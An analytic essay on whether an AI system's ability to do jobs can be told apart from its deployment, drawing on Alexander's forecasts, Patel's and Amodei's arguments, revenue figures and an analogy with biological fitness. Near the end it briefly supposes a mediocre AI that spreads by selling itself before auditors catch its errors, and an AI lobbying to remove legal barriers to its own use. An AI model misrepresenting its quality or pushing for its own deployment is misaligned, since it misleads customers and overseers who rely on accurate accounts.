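# Can an AI's ability to do a job be separated from its being deployed to do it?

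## What it means to say that a machine can do a job

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Its exact meaning is unsettled, but many definitions count a system as AGI once it can do most of the jobs that people do for pay. These definitions depend on what "can" means. A machine might be able to do a job that nobody has given it, because the law reserves the job for humans or because employers have not noticed what the machine can do. Some people disagree, arguing that a system able to do a job would already be doing it. They see no need to distinguish ability from deployment.

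In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguished between AI being able to do jobs and actually doing them. He defined AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs", and the diffusion gap as the time between the arrival of such an AI and when AI actually does half of those jobs. He put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gave the diffusion gap a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. He offered no 75% figure because by then he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. He made all these estimates on the assumption that no nuclear war or similar catastrophe intervenes and that governments do not agree to pause AI research.

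Alexander bases his ten-year median on a comparison with the personal computer. He estimates that PCs took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster. The gap could be shorter for AGI because it could do the work of the IT department that a firm would otherwise have to hire before adopting it. Regulation could make the gap longer, and accounts for nearly all of the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. He also gives even odds that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow AGI within four years. In most of the futures he imagines, then, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading through offices.

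### A bet about employment

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten rejected this, writing that if AGI arrives by 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year. The commenter said Alexander should therefore accept a 3:1 bet, losing $1,000 if employment does not collapse and winning $3,000 if it does. Those odds are fair for an event with a one-in-four chance. They are fair to Alexander only if a collapse in employment is as likely as AGI itself, an assumption that leaves out the diffusion gap.

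Other commenters did account for the gap between what AI "can do" and what it "does do". One multiplied a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 by a 25% chance that the gap is under three years, which gives one in sixteen, or about 6%. A fair bet at that probability would pay 15:1, and a person who took it at 3:1 would expect to lose $750 for every $1,000 staked. The estimate is rough because it treats the two events as independent. The commenter was unsure that they are, and a burst of very fast progress might well bring both about. The 6% also describes the situation around 2030, and the chance that AI does half of all knowledge work by the end of 2027 is lower still. Another commenter called the whole inference a non sequitur, arguing that a demonstration in controlled settings is a long way from a system that a business can plug in and rely on.

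Someone then proposed a milder bet, that knowledge employment would fall 5% by the end of 2027, since losing half of all jobs over ten years averages 5% a year. Another participant answered that the change might come unevenly, with several quiet years and then a rush. Others doubted that employment would fall even where firms did hand work to machines. If total output grew more than tenfold, one wrote, the tenth of the work left to people would be as large as all of it had been before. Another reported that their company had stopped hiring junior engineers but would probably keep the ones it had, because firing people is unpleasant. A machine's ability to do a job therefore reduces employment only if firms give it the work and then employ fewer people as a result.

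It is still easy to see why people want to bet on employment, since it can be counted. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes an earlier wager that the writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander, on whether the economy would stay basically "normal" through February 2029. DeBoer chose indicators such as unemployment, GDP and wages because he thinks nobody has defined "AGI" well enough to stop people from changing the standard later. The comments on Alexander's post partly support him. One reader thought that Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, already met the 90% bar. Another answered that it plainly did not, because it refused anything to do with biology and got stuck in loops when writing code. If that reader was right about the refusals, they were a restriction the developer had imposed, whereas the loops were a failure at the work itself, and employment statistics could not have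 distinguished the two.

### Ability, use and thresholds

Capability, or ability, is what a system would reliably succeed at if someone set it to work under stated conditions. Deployment is actually setting it to work on a job. Adoption, or uptake, is how widely it is deployed across firms, workers or tasks. One of Alexander's commenters, who works close to the public sector, gave an example that shows the difference. The commenter's employer blocks ordinary language models on office computers and provides only a basic chatbot. While working from home one day, the commenter used Anthropic's model Claude on a personal laptop to look through some public data, and saved about half an hour. Claude had been just as capable the day before, so only its deployment had changed, and one laptop made almost no difference to adoption.

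A capability threshold, such as Alexander's 90%, is a stated level of ability that people use to settle a forecast, trigger a duty or justify a label. The end of his diffusion gap is an uptake threshold, because it depends on what AI is doing in the economy. Different writers, including Alexander, attach the label "AGI" to different thresholds.

The choice of threshold determines what a forecast predicts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the existence of a capability, perhaps only inside the company that built it, from its integration into widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and researchers checked it. Under this distinction, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an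 economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. Sarma and colleagues would base labour and education policy on economic effects, which leave time to observe and adjust. They would base safety and security measures on capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people use it, and a government that waited for adoption figures would act too late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie extra precautions to specific dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks.

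### Tasks and jobs

Alexander's threshold is met when an AI can do 90% of jobs, each of them in full. Some of the commenters who argued about "the last 10%" misread this as 90% of the work within each job, which is a much weaker condition.

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reading a scan or drafting a clause. A job combines tasks with judging which of them matter today, learning on the spot, taking responsibility for the outcome and dealing with other people. Tests tend to cover only a sample of the tasks. *AI as Normal Technology*, in a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The essay argues that the exam emphasises knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at retrieving, and gives little weight to the skills of legal practice that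 are hard to test on a computer.

Economists still have good reason to start from tasks, because a new technology seldom replaces a whole occupation at once. But the economist Joshua Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that analysts go wrong when they treat a job as a checklist and cross off the exposed tasks. He discusses a remark that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in May 2026: if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans imagines a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents. The same 90% share of automated tasks could have two outcomes. The lawyer might spend the time on the client's aims and on strategy, and do better work for more clients, or there might be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers.

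Part of the answer lies in how the tasks combine. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. With ten tasks of quality *q*₁ to *q*₁₀, each between 0 and 1, the quality of the whole is

*Q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₁₀.

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and its overall quality is the product of the quality of each task. A system that does nine tasks perfectly and the tenth at a quality of 0.1 averages 0.91 across the tasks, but the quality of the whole job is only 0.1. A system that does every task at 0.95 does better, at 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. In other jobs the tasks simply add up, and failing at one in ten reduces output by about a tenth. So we can't tell from a figure such as "90% of tasks" how well a system does the job unless we also know how the tasks depend on each other.

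Radiology provides an example of such dependence. A hospital might have a system that reads scans, sorts the worklist, compares each scan with earlier ones, drafts the report, checks imaging orders, adjusts scanning protocols, sends out results, answers technologists' questions and prepares teaching cases. The tenth task is talking with a surgeon about a scan that does not fit the patient's symptoms, when someone has to commit to a reading and answer for it. The hospital still needs a radiologist for that conversation, so the system does not do the job even though it does nine of the ten tasks. The radiologist also has to study the scan before the conversation, which means repeating part of the first task.

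Garicano, Li and Wu generalise the point in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. They argue that labour markets price jobs rather than tasks, and that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks. When separation costs little (a weak bundle), a firm can give one task to a machine and leave a narrower job for a person, whereas a job whose tasks are costly to separate (a strong bundle) tends to stay whole.

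Real radiologists are further from replacement by image-reading software than the imagined ones. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, cites a 2012 study of three hospitals where staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader objected that the remainder includes teaching, meals, and surgical-style procedures that many radiologists never perform, so the share for a typical radiologist is probably higher. Still, 36% is far below the nine tenths assumed for the imagined radiologists.

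In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but in 2025 American residency programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places. Mousa's explanation includes both the software's limits and resistance to its use. Models that beat radiologists on benchmarks can lose up to 20 percentage points of performance on data from other hospitals, and they cover a limited part of the job. Both facts count against the claim that software can do a radiologist's work. She also reports that regulators and insurers resist systems that read scans with no doctor involved. That resistance could continue even if the software were excellent, so we can't tell from the record number of training places how much each cause contributed.

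Jobs also change once machines take over some of the work. A University of Hong Kong case study describes iKang, a Chinese company with more than 150 medical centres, where AI changed the kind of radiologist the company needed but did not remove the need for radiologists. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) observes more broadly that AI can split and regroup jobs even when it fully automates none of their tasks. Gans describes how a hospital might regroup the work, either by having radiologists monitor the software as well as consult or by giving the monitoring to a separate specialist. A claim that a machine can do "the radiologist's job" therefore needs to specify a date, because a system might be able to do the job as it stood in 2025 but not the job that hospitals later build around the system.

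Learning on the job complicates Alexander's distinction between ability and diffusion. He counts the time firms spend onboarding an AI and training it for a particular use as part of the diffusion gap, but he also lists a possible failure of continuous learning among the reasons AGI might come late. These claims are compatible, because a capable AI that hasn't been shown a firm's files still needs to be deployed, whereas an AI that has seen them every day for a year and retained nothing lacks an ability. The two cases may look much the same to an observer in the first months, though.

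### Definition, evidence and prediction

Someone who says that an able system would already be at work may be making any of three claims.

One is a definition on which being able to do a job means doing it at some scale. Alexander's diffusion gap would then be zero whatever firms and regulators did, and estimating it would be pointless. The definition also gives an odd account of the commenter with the laptop, since Claude would have gained an ability when its user stayed at home.

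Another is the claim that adoption is evidence of capability and lack of adoption is evidence of incapacity, much as an empty restaurant is evidence of bad food. This claim treats capability and adoption as distinct. The strength of the evidence depends on how quickly capable systems are usually adopted.

The remaining claim is a prediction that capability soon leads to adoption. Alexander's commenter was making this prediction, with "soon" meaning before the end of 2027. History and economics can help us judge whether it is true. But it treats ability and adoption as two separate events, so nobody can consistently present it as a discovery about the world while also holding that the two are the same by definition.

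The strength of the evidential claim depends on the prediction, as Alexander's numbers show. Suppose that a company announces an AI that meets his 90% threshold, and an observer thinks the announcement is as likely to be true as false. Three years later, AI still does less than half of knowledge work. On Alexander's estimate, this would happen three times in four if the announcement was true, and almost always if it was false. By Bayes' rule, the observer should lower the probability that it was true only from 50% to about 43%. A second observer, who also started at 50% but was 95% sure that able systems would do at least half the work within three years, should drop to about 5% on the same evidence. The two observers can agree on what ability is and still differ over how fast firms, regulators and workers respond to it.

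## The argument that a system able to do the job would already be doing it

Someone who thinks that able systems quickly find work can argue from low adoption to a lack of ability. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Employers buy labour that is as good as what they have and cheaper.
2. A system able to do a job could also handle its own onboarding, meaning the setup and familiarisation that any new worker needs.
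3. No other barrier keeps such a system out of work everywhere for long.
4. Employers have handed over only a small part of their work to AI.
5. So today's systems cannot do the jobs.

The first three premises imply that a system able to do the job would soon be widely used if it were also cheap. The fourth premise is that no system is widely used for the job. In this argument, low adoption is only evidence that no system can do the job, so an able system could still go unused for a short time.

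### Patel's essay and Byrnes's immigrants

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks firms get so little value from AI models outside programming because the models lack abilities that most jobs require. People who are impressed by the models often say instead that every technology takes time to spread. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls this explanation "cope for missing capabilities", "cope" being slang for a comforting excuse.

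Patel compares adopting human-level AI with hiring people. A human-level AI could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes, and it could take over whatever the company's other AI workers had already learned. Hiring a person is also risky, because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive. Economists call this a lemons market, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about. A firm that had vetted one copy of an AI could start a second without taking that risk again. Since companies hire people constantly despite these difficulties, Patel expects them to take on human-level AI much more readily.

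He borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" manage to join an economy immediately. Byrnes says AGI will be able to do whatever they do. Someone who thinks of AI as a capable newcomer looking for work, rather than as a new kind of machine, will expect the adjustment to take weeks or months instead of decades.

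Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which describes three views of how AI will enter a new field such as industrial design. Economists expect people to do the research and development needed to adapt AI to the work. Many who expect AGI from language models think other AIs will do it. Byrnes thinks no such adaptation will be needed, because an AGI that wanted to design industrial products could work out how, just as people with ordinary human brains do.

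The strength of this argument depends on the definition of AGI. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, defines it as something that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies and learning new skills. Such a system could create a job for itself if nobody offered it one, so the comparison with immigrants is nearly true by definition. The comparison is less secure for Alexander's AGI, which can do 90% of knowledge work jobs but might be hopeless at starting a business. It gives no reason to think that a system that only prepares tax returns, however well, could arrange its own employment.

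Byrnes's immigrants are also unusually fortunate. Many skilled people take years to find work that matches their training, and some, such as foreign-trained doctors, need a licence first. Even the fortunate ones enter an economy already set up to employ people. It has standard contracts and rules about who is liable for mistakes, and employers know roughly what they can trust a qualified accountant to do. Somebody has to adapt all of this for an AI.

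Byrnes's own forecast also allows for an extremely able system that does no one's job. He expects that language models will never become AGI but that a different kind of AI later will. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that this new kind probably won't be deployed at all before it becomes superintelligent. Its engineers would gain more from improving it than from selling it, and they might hold it back over safety concerns or to study it. He thinks this stage before superintelligence would last two years at most.

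### Laboratory revenue and wages

Patel's evidence for low adoption is the AI laboratories' revenue. He estimates that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks employers would spend trillions on AI that could match them. He wrote that the laboratories' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times too small, because the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers.

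His figure of ten thousand was too large by about a factor of ten. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1 billion to $9–10 billion over 2025. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reported OpenAI's annualised revenue. Together the two companies were taking in about $30 billion a year. Ten thousand times that is $300 trillion, more than twice the output of the world economy. In the interview, Patel put the wages of all human workers at upwards of $50 trillion, which is about 1,700 times the two companies' revenue, or a little over three orders of magnitude more.

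Revenue has risen a great deal since then. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported Anthropic's run rate at the end of July. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources. The two figures total about $135 billion. Neither is audited, and both are revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year. The OpenAI figure is especially uncertain because an August report put it only a little above $40 billion.

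The table compares both totals with three sums taken from Patel's remarks.

| Yearly sum | Compared with $30 billion (end of 2025) | Compared with $135 billion (July–September 2026, unaudited) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 trillion, the wages of all workers | 1,700 times as large (3.2 orders of magnitude) | 370 times as large (2.6 orders) |
| $10 trillion, a low estimate of knowledge workers' wages | 330 times as large (2.5 orders) | 74 times as large (1.9 orders) |
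| $1 trillion, a low estimate of what employers would spend on AGI | 33 times as large (1.5 orders) | 7 times as large (0.9 orders) |

Patel's broader observation still holds after the correction, because employers pay far less for AI than for people. But the gap has been closing faster than he seems to have expected. He predicted that the models would start to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and if the press reports are right, two companies passed the first hundred billion in 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, notes that revenue predictions for both companies have consistently been too low.

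There is a more serious difficulty with comparing revenue and wages. A laboratory's revenue depends on what it charges as well as on how much work its models do. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of knowledge work, measured by what people would have earned for doing it, and that the sellers charge a fraction *p* of the human wage. If the total wage bill is *W*, then their revenue is

*R* = *s* × *p* × *W*.

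With *R* at $135 billion and *W* at $10 trillion, *s* × *p* is 1.35%. If AI labour cost as much as human labour, AI would be doing 1.35% of knowledge work. At a tenth of the human price it would be doing 13.5%, and at a fiftieth, about two thirds. Two thirds is not a realistic estimate, since offices are still full of people doing the work and a good deal of the revenue comes from uses that replace no paid labour. But the revenue figure alone is compatible with AI doing very different amounts of work.

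Competition is the main reason to expect a low price. When several companies sell models of similar quality, each can win customers by undercutting the others, until the price approaches the cost of running the models. Most of the benefit then goes to the customers. In his own essay, Patel expects such competition to stay fierce, with the three biggest laboratories trading places every month or so, because something has so far prevented any of them from keeping a lead.

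The pseudonymous writer parrotrobot, in *parrotrobot's shortform*, uses farm machinery to illustrate the problem. Someone in 1800 who wants to know how much the machines will matter asks what share of the 2025 economy is devoted to them. The answer is a tiny number, and so is the answer for top hats. Concluding that neither was important would be a mistake. Machinery made food so cheap to produce that farming shrank as a share of the economy, while top hats went out of fashion.

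Patel can answer part of this. If AI labour cost a tenth as much as human labour, firms might buy twenty times as much of it, and the sellers would earn twice what people had earned for the original work. Prices also can't fall very far while chips are scarce, because customers will bid against each other to use them. Low revenue is therefore still some evidence that AI can't do most knowledge work, though weaker than the ratio of revenue to wages makes it look.

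The scarcity of chips also weakens the premise that no barrier holds everywhere for long. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a laboratory must decide early how much computing capacity it will want. Amodei told Patel that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To prepare for that, he said, the company would have to commit to about $5 trillion of computing over five years, and it would then go bankrupt if its revenue came to only $800 billion. Anthropic therefore orders less than it would need under its most optimistic forecast.

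If a model able to do most knowledge work appeared next year, its developer would have ordered the chips before knowing this, and would have ordered cautiously. It could not run enough copies to staff the world's offices even if every employer wanted them. A reader who replied to Byrnes similarly said that the limit would shift from demand for cheap AGI to how fast electricity and chips could be scaled up. Byrnes thinks these shortages wouldn't last, because people or AGIs would redesign products around whatever was scarce. But the shortages would affect every country and industry at once, so finding a more willing employer would not get around them.

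### Electricity, computers and willing buyers

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity, computers and the internet did. They argue that a better model raises productivity only after people have built useful products with it, trained workers to use them, reorganised their firms and settled the relevant laws and norms. Human institutions limit how quickly these steps can happen, however fast the models improve.

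The electrification of factories is the standard example. Practical electric motors existed by the late nineteenth century but did not transform manufacturing until roughly fifty years later. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big improvement came from giving each machine its own motor, which let the owner arrange the machines in the order the work passed between them. This required redesigning the building and the equipment.

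Alexander's figure of twenty years for the personal computer is less pessimistic, but it also shows that employers do not always rush to buy what would help them. If AI follows a similar path, we should expect low adoption a year or two after a model's release, whether or not the model is any good.

This matters for Patel's inference because he was writing about very recent systems. He says that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Since AI has not brought in trillions in revenue, he concludes that the jobs require more than he had realised. He may well be right, but revenue in December 2025 came mostly from decisions customers had made about earlier models. Even if diffusion took only a year, that revenue could not have reflected what Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, could do.

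The history of motors and PCs has a weakness as a guide to AI, however. People had to redesign factories around motors and set up office networks for PCs, whereas an AI might do this kind of work itself. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a firm signing a contract with an AI company and the AI starting to integrate itself with the firm's systems the next day. The AI could also draw up a plan for training the staff to use it. Diffusion would then depend much less on how quickly people learn.

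Economists distinguish between complements, which make a worker more productive, and substitutes, which replace the worker. An illustrator may need years to master a new drawing program, but a client who only wants a cheap picture can switch to an image generator in an evening. Electric motors and PCs were largely complements in the factories and offices that adopted them slowly, so their history is little guide to how quickly people would adopt a system that needs no user.

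Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI agents will work as drop-in replacements for employees, and expect that firms will have to test them carefully and fit them into existing work. If they are right, AI will continue to spread at the pace of a technology that complements workers rather than replacing them. Patel could accept that prediction and still count it as support for his view, since a worker who can't simply be dropped into a job is in one respect less able than a person who can. The historical cases can't settle which description is right, because technologies like the electric motor were never potential replacements for factory managers.

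The premise that employers buy labour which is as good and cheaper has another gap, because a system that can do the work is not necessarily cheaper than the people who do it now. In *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, the definition of transformative AI (TAI) covers systems that outperform humans in all cognitive and physical labour, but the paper adds that such systems might still cost more than people, in which case they would not spread. It predicts that adoption will take much longer in developing countries, where wages are lower. An AI might therefore replace an accountant in Zurich but not one in Dhaka, even if it could do both jobs equally well.

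"As good" also depends on which workers the AI has to match. In a longer version of his essay, Patel points out that a small number of very capable people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, whereas all copies of a model are about equally capable, so comparing the model with a median worker overstates how much value it can add. He offers this as a reason why impressive models earn less than people expect. It also means that an AI could match most knowledge workers while employers still had good reason to spend most of their money on the workers it couldn't match.

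Competition between employers is the best support for the premise that other barriers soon give way. If an AI could do the accounts better and for less, some firm would use it, cut its prices and take customers from firms that refused. Alexander makes a similar argument about regulation. He thinks that governments will not require approval for AI in every kind of job, and that success in the unregulated jobs will provide evidence that helps AI win approval in the others. He notes that regulation delayed even the self-driving car company Waymo by only about five years.

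Five years is short compared with the time electricity took to spread, but long compared with the age of any model Patel was discussing. "No barrier holds for long" can therefore be true on a historical timescale and still be useless for judging a system released last spring. Competition is also slow, because a firm with better accounting software takes time to win its rivals' customers.

### Amodei's reply to Patel

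Patel put his argument to Amodei in a February 2026 interview. Amodei agreed that "diffusion" had become a buzzword that people use to suggest AI isn't a big deal. But he thought the delays were real and did not come only from the models' limitations. He said AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. A developer can set it up with very little effort, and the product allows someone at a large company to start as soon as someone at a startup. Yet individual enthusiasts and young startups adopt such products many months before a large company that sells food, for example. The large company has to put the purchase through legal review, check security and compliance, and arrange access for everyone. Someone has to persuade its leaders that spending $50 million makes sense, and the leaders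 then have to explain the decision to managers two levels below them and plan how to introduce the tool to 3,000 developers.

The comparison is useful because both companies have access to the same model. If the startup has used it productively for six months and the food company has only just finished its legal review, the difference can't be due to the model's general abilities. An able system can evidently go unused for a while. The example is less helpful for explaining years of low adoption, since the delay Amodei describes lasts only months. A large company may also have older and messier code that the tool handles badly, in which case part of the delay does reflect the tool's abilities. And Amodei sells Claude Code, so he has an interest in attributing slow sales to his customers' procedures.

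Patel accepted that such procedures would cause "a slight slowdown", but he rejected the idea that the models already had the abilities and only diffusion was holding back deployment. Amodei rejected it too, saying that he did not believe AGI had basically arrived. He named reliable computer use as a missing ability that was holding back deployment. Models had gone from roughly 15% to 65–70% on OSWorld, a benchmark for that skill, in about fifteen months, but he thought they still had to become more dependable. Patel said he still hires people to pick the best clips from a transcript because he can't coach a model over time as he would an employee. He rates the models seven out of ten at the task. Both men attributed some of the missing deployment to the models' limitations, though whether most work requires learning on the job is a separate dispute.

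Amodei also made a remark that sounds much like the argument he was resisting. He expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and he told Patel that if it existed, "we would know it", as would everyone in Washington, though people in rural areas might not. But people can know about a system without employing it. Elsewhere in the interview, he estimated that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one or two years after such a system arrived, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. On his view, an extremely capable system would be widely known throughout that period without yet doing most of the paid work it eventually would.

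If the system discovered cures for many diseases, Amodei said, somebody would still have to manufacture the drugs and get them through regulation, which might account for some of that time. Getting COVID vaccines to everyone took a year and a half. Polio persists in a few remote places some fifty years after a vaccine became available, though he regards it as the most difficult case, not a typical one.

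The later revenue reports are relevant to Amodei's prediction that adoption would be fast. He guessed in February that Anthropic's growth of about tenfold a year would slow somewhat during 2026. Growth at that tenfold rate would have raised annualized revenue from $10 billion in January to about $38 billion by the end of July. If the $65 billion that Reuters reported is correct, growth sped up instead. Businesses can evidently increase their spending very quickly when a product suits them.

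This evidence makes it harder for Patel to maintain that adoption is small, but it strengthens his inference for any job in which AI remains unused. If firms can adopt a useful system within months, a system they have ignored for three years probably has something wrong with it. The growth is better evidence about programming than about other jobs, though, because programming tools are easy to install and the law seldom interferes. A hospital could take much longer to adopt an equally good system.

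### Doing a job and getting it

The premise about onboarding combines the ability to do a job with the ability to get it, which takes further skills such as finding the employer, persuading a manager, negotiating a contract and satisfying the security department. A superb bookkeeper who interviews badly may stay unemployed for a year without becoming worse at bookkeeping, and a careless one may stay employed through charm.

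The same holds for an AI that does only bookkeeping. If it keeps a company's accounts perfectly once someone has connected it to the company's bank records, it can do the work under those conditions, even if it can't find the records on its own or convince a finance director to hand them over. Patel gives reading a company's message history as an AI's great advantage in onboarding. The AI may need only minutes to read the messages, but someone with authority must first grant it access, and that decision can take months.

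A more general system is more likely to have both abilities. Alexander's threshold of 90% of knowledge work jobs allows few exceptions, so an AI that met it could probably work as a salesperson, an IT consultant, a procurement lawyer or a lobbyist. People in these jobs currently get new technology into companies and past regulators, so such an AI could plausibly handle its own onboarding. Alexander's scenarios with a very short diffusion gap rely on a similar premise, that AI quickly becomes superintelligent at managing its own diffusion.

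Even if an AI can do a job, someone still has to assign it that job. One of the small obstacles Amodei listed to using AI inside a company was old software that checks code before release and would have to be rewritten. He said the model could do the rewriting, but "I have to tell the model to do that", and this takes time. Selling and lobbying are jobs too, so an AI that can do them may also go unused. Its developer is the most likely to use it for them first. Anthropic, for example, would like to grow even faster than it does, so it has a strong reason to use a model that is good at selling for sales.

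Success would also depend on other people's decisions. Even the best possible lobbyist can fail to persuade a legislature. Professional associations that want to keep a task for their members can hire their own lobbyists, perhaps using copies of the same model. Better advocacy does not remove the barrier when both sides have equally good advocates. Some customers might also want a human for reasons unrelated to quality.

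Suppose a company announces an AI that can both do accountants' work and overcome whatever keeps it from being hired. Adoption should then take no longer than it takes to sell and install the system, obtain permission and build enough computing capacity. If hardly anyone has used it after ten years, the announcement was almost certainly false. The AI may be bad at accounting, or it may be excellent at accounting but unable to persuade the profession and its regulators to accept it. Patel's conclusion requires the first explanation, but low adoption alone doesn't show which one is correct.

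Wide adoption doesn't prove that an AI can do a job either. An AI that was mediocre at accounting could be widely adopted because it was very good at selling itself. It could spread through thousands of firms before their auditors found the errors.

A developer might also forbid a very persuasive system from lobbying for a law that would let it practise. If the system obeyed, it would leave in place a barrier it could remove, and the accountants would keep their jobs.

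## When defining capability by adoption is circular, and when it is not

Patel treats low adoption as evidence that AI models lack certain abilities. Someone might go further and use an adoption definition, under which a system is "capable" of a job only if firms widely use it for that job.

If capability is defined by adoption, it cannot explain adoption. Suppose that insurers have bought one claims-handling program and ignored another. Saying that they did so because only the first is capable would just restate that they use the first and not the second. The forecast that insurers will adopt any capable system is also circular. No observation could count against it, because a system that insurers kept ignoring would not qualify as capable.

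Defining capability by adoption is circular only when someone then uses the label to explain or predict the same adoption it was based on. As Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, definitions are not empirical hypotheses, so no result refutes them. A statistician could define an occupation as "AI-capable" once AI does half of its work, then count such occupations every year. If she forecast that there would be fifty by 2030, she could easily be wrong. She could also find out whether wages fall in these occupations, or whether those that qualify this year still qualify in five years. Thresholds based on profit or growth can be just as informative.

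Adding a delay to the definition does not help much. A system could count as capable today if firms will widely use it within five years, which would allow a new product to be capable before anyone has had time to buy it. But the claim that capable systems spread within five years would still be true by definition. Nobody could tell whether a new system is capable without first forecasting its adoption, so its capability couldn't be a reason for the forecast.

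### Two copies of one system

Suppose an AI system handles insurance claims by reading each one, checking it against the policy, asking for missing documents and deciding what to pay. An insurer in each of two countries tests an identical copy on the same 1,000 past claims. Each copy decides 970 correctly, more than the insurers' own staff do. The first country permits the system, and within a year it handles most claims there. The second country's law requires a person to decide every claim, so the insurer there doesn't use its copy.

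Under the adoption definition, only the first copy can handle claims. If the second country repeals its law and insurers there start using the system, the second copy becomes capable too, even though nobody has retrained it or given it new tools and it would decide each of the 1,000 claims exactly as before.

A defender of the definition could reply that there is no contradiction. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby in another city, although nothing in the woman has changed. "Employed" and "licensed" work in the same way, and perhaps "capable" does too. This is consistent, but people would then need another word for what both copies had when they passed the trial. The second country's regulator would need it most. Suppose she will permit the system only if it can handle claims properly. On the adoption definition, it can't do so until she permits it, so a system's ability could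 never be a reason for lifting a ban.

The defender might say instead that adoption anywhere is enough, because ability belongs to the model and not to a particular copy. Both copies then count as capable from the start. But the second copy's ability now depends on a foreign law, and if the first country imposed a ban of its own, both copies would lose the ability once insurers complied. The definition also makes it impossible to say that everyone is using a system that can't do the job. If insurers in a third country bought a cheap system that got 400 of the 1,000 claims wrong, it would still count as capable.

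### Fitness and reproduction

Philosophers of biology have dealt with a similar circularity in "survival of the fittest". If an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it actually leaves, then the claim that the fittest organisms leave the most offspring is true by definition and can't explain why one kind of animal replaced another.

In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered this charge with what Sober (2001) describes as the propensity interpretation of fitness. A propensity is a tendency that may or may not show itself, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. On this view, fitness is an organism's tendency to leave offspring in its environment, and its usual measure is the expected number of offspring. If *p*₁ is the probability of leaving exactly one, *p*₂ the probability of leaving exactly two, and so on, then

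*E* = (1 × *p*₁) + (2 × *p*₂) + (3 × *p*₃) + …

An animal with a 50% chance of leaving four offspring and a 50% chance of leaving none has two expected offspring. Suppose lightning kills one of two identical twins before it can breed, while the other has four young. The twins were equally fit and differed only in luck. Someone who defines fitness as actual offspring can't say this, because they have to count the dead twin as less fit.

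The twins resemble the two copies of the claims system in that they had the same tendencies, but outside circumstances gave them different histories. This parallel suggests defining ability by what a system would do if someone set it to work, whether or not anyone does.

The parallel fails because fitness is a tendency to reproduce, and its exact counterpart would be a system's tendency to win users, which we might call its adoptability. Ability is a tendency to decide claims correctly, and insurers might not tend to buy systems that have it. Fitness depends on the surroundings, and a polar bear would lose most of its fitness in the Sahara. Adoptability likewise depends on the law, the price and the seller's reputation. As we would expect, the copy in the second country has almost no adoptability while the ban lasts and gains some when the ban ends. Replacing adoption with adoptability would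 therefore remove the circle, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether the system can handle claims.

Statements that link ability to adoption are easier to test than statements that link fitness to reproduction. Even on the propensity interpretation, "fitter animals tend to leave more offspring" is close to true by definition. Biologists learn more by asking which features make an animal fit in a given place, such as thick fur in a cold climate, and whether its young inherit them. But "insurers tend to adopt systems that can handle claims" describes how insurers behave, and a survey could show that it is false.

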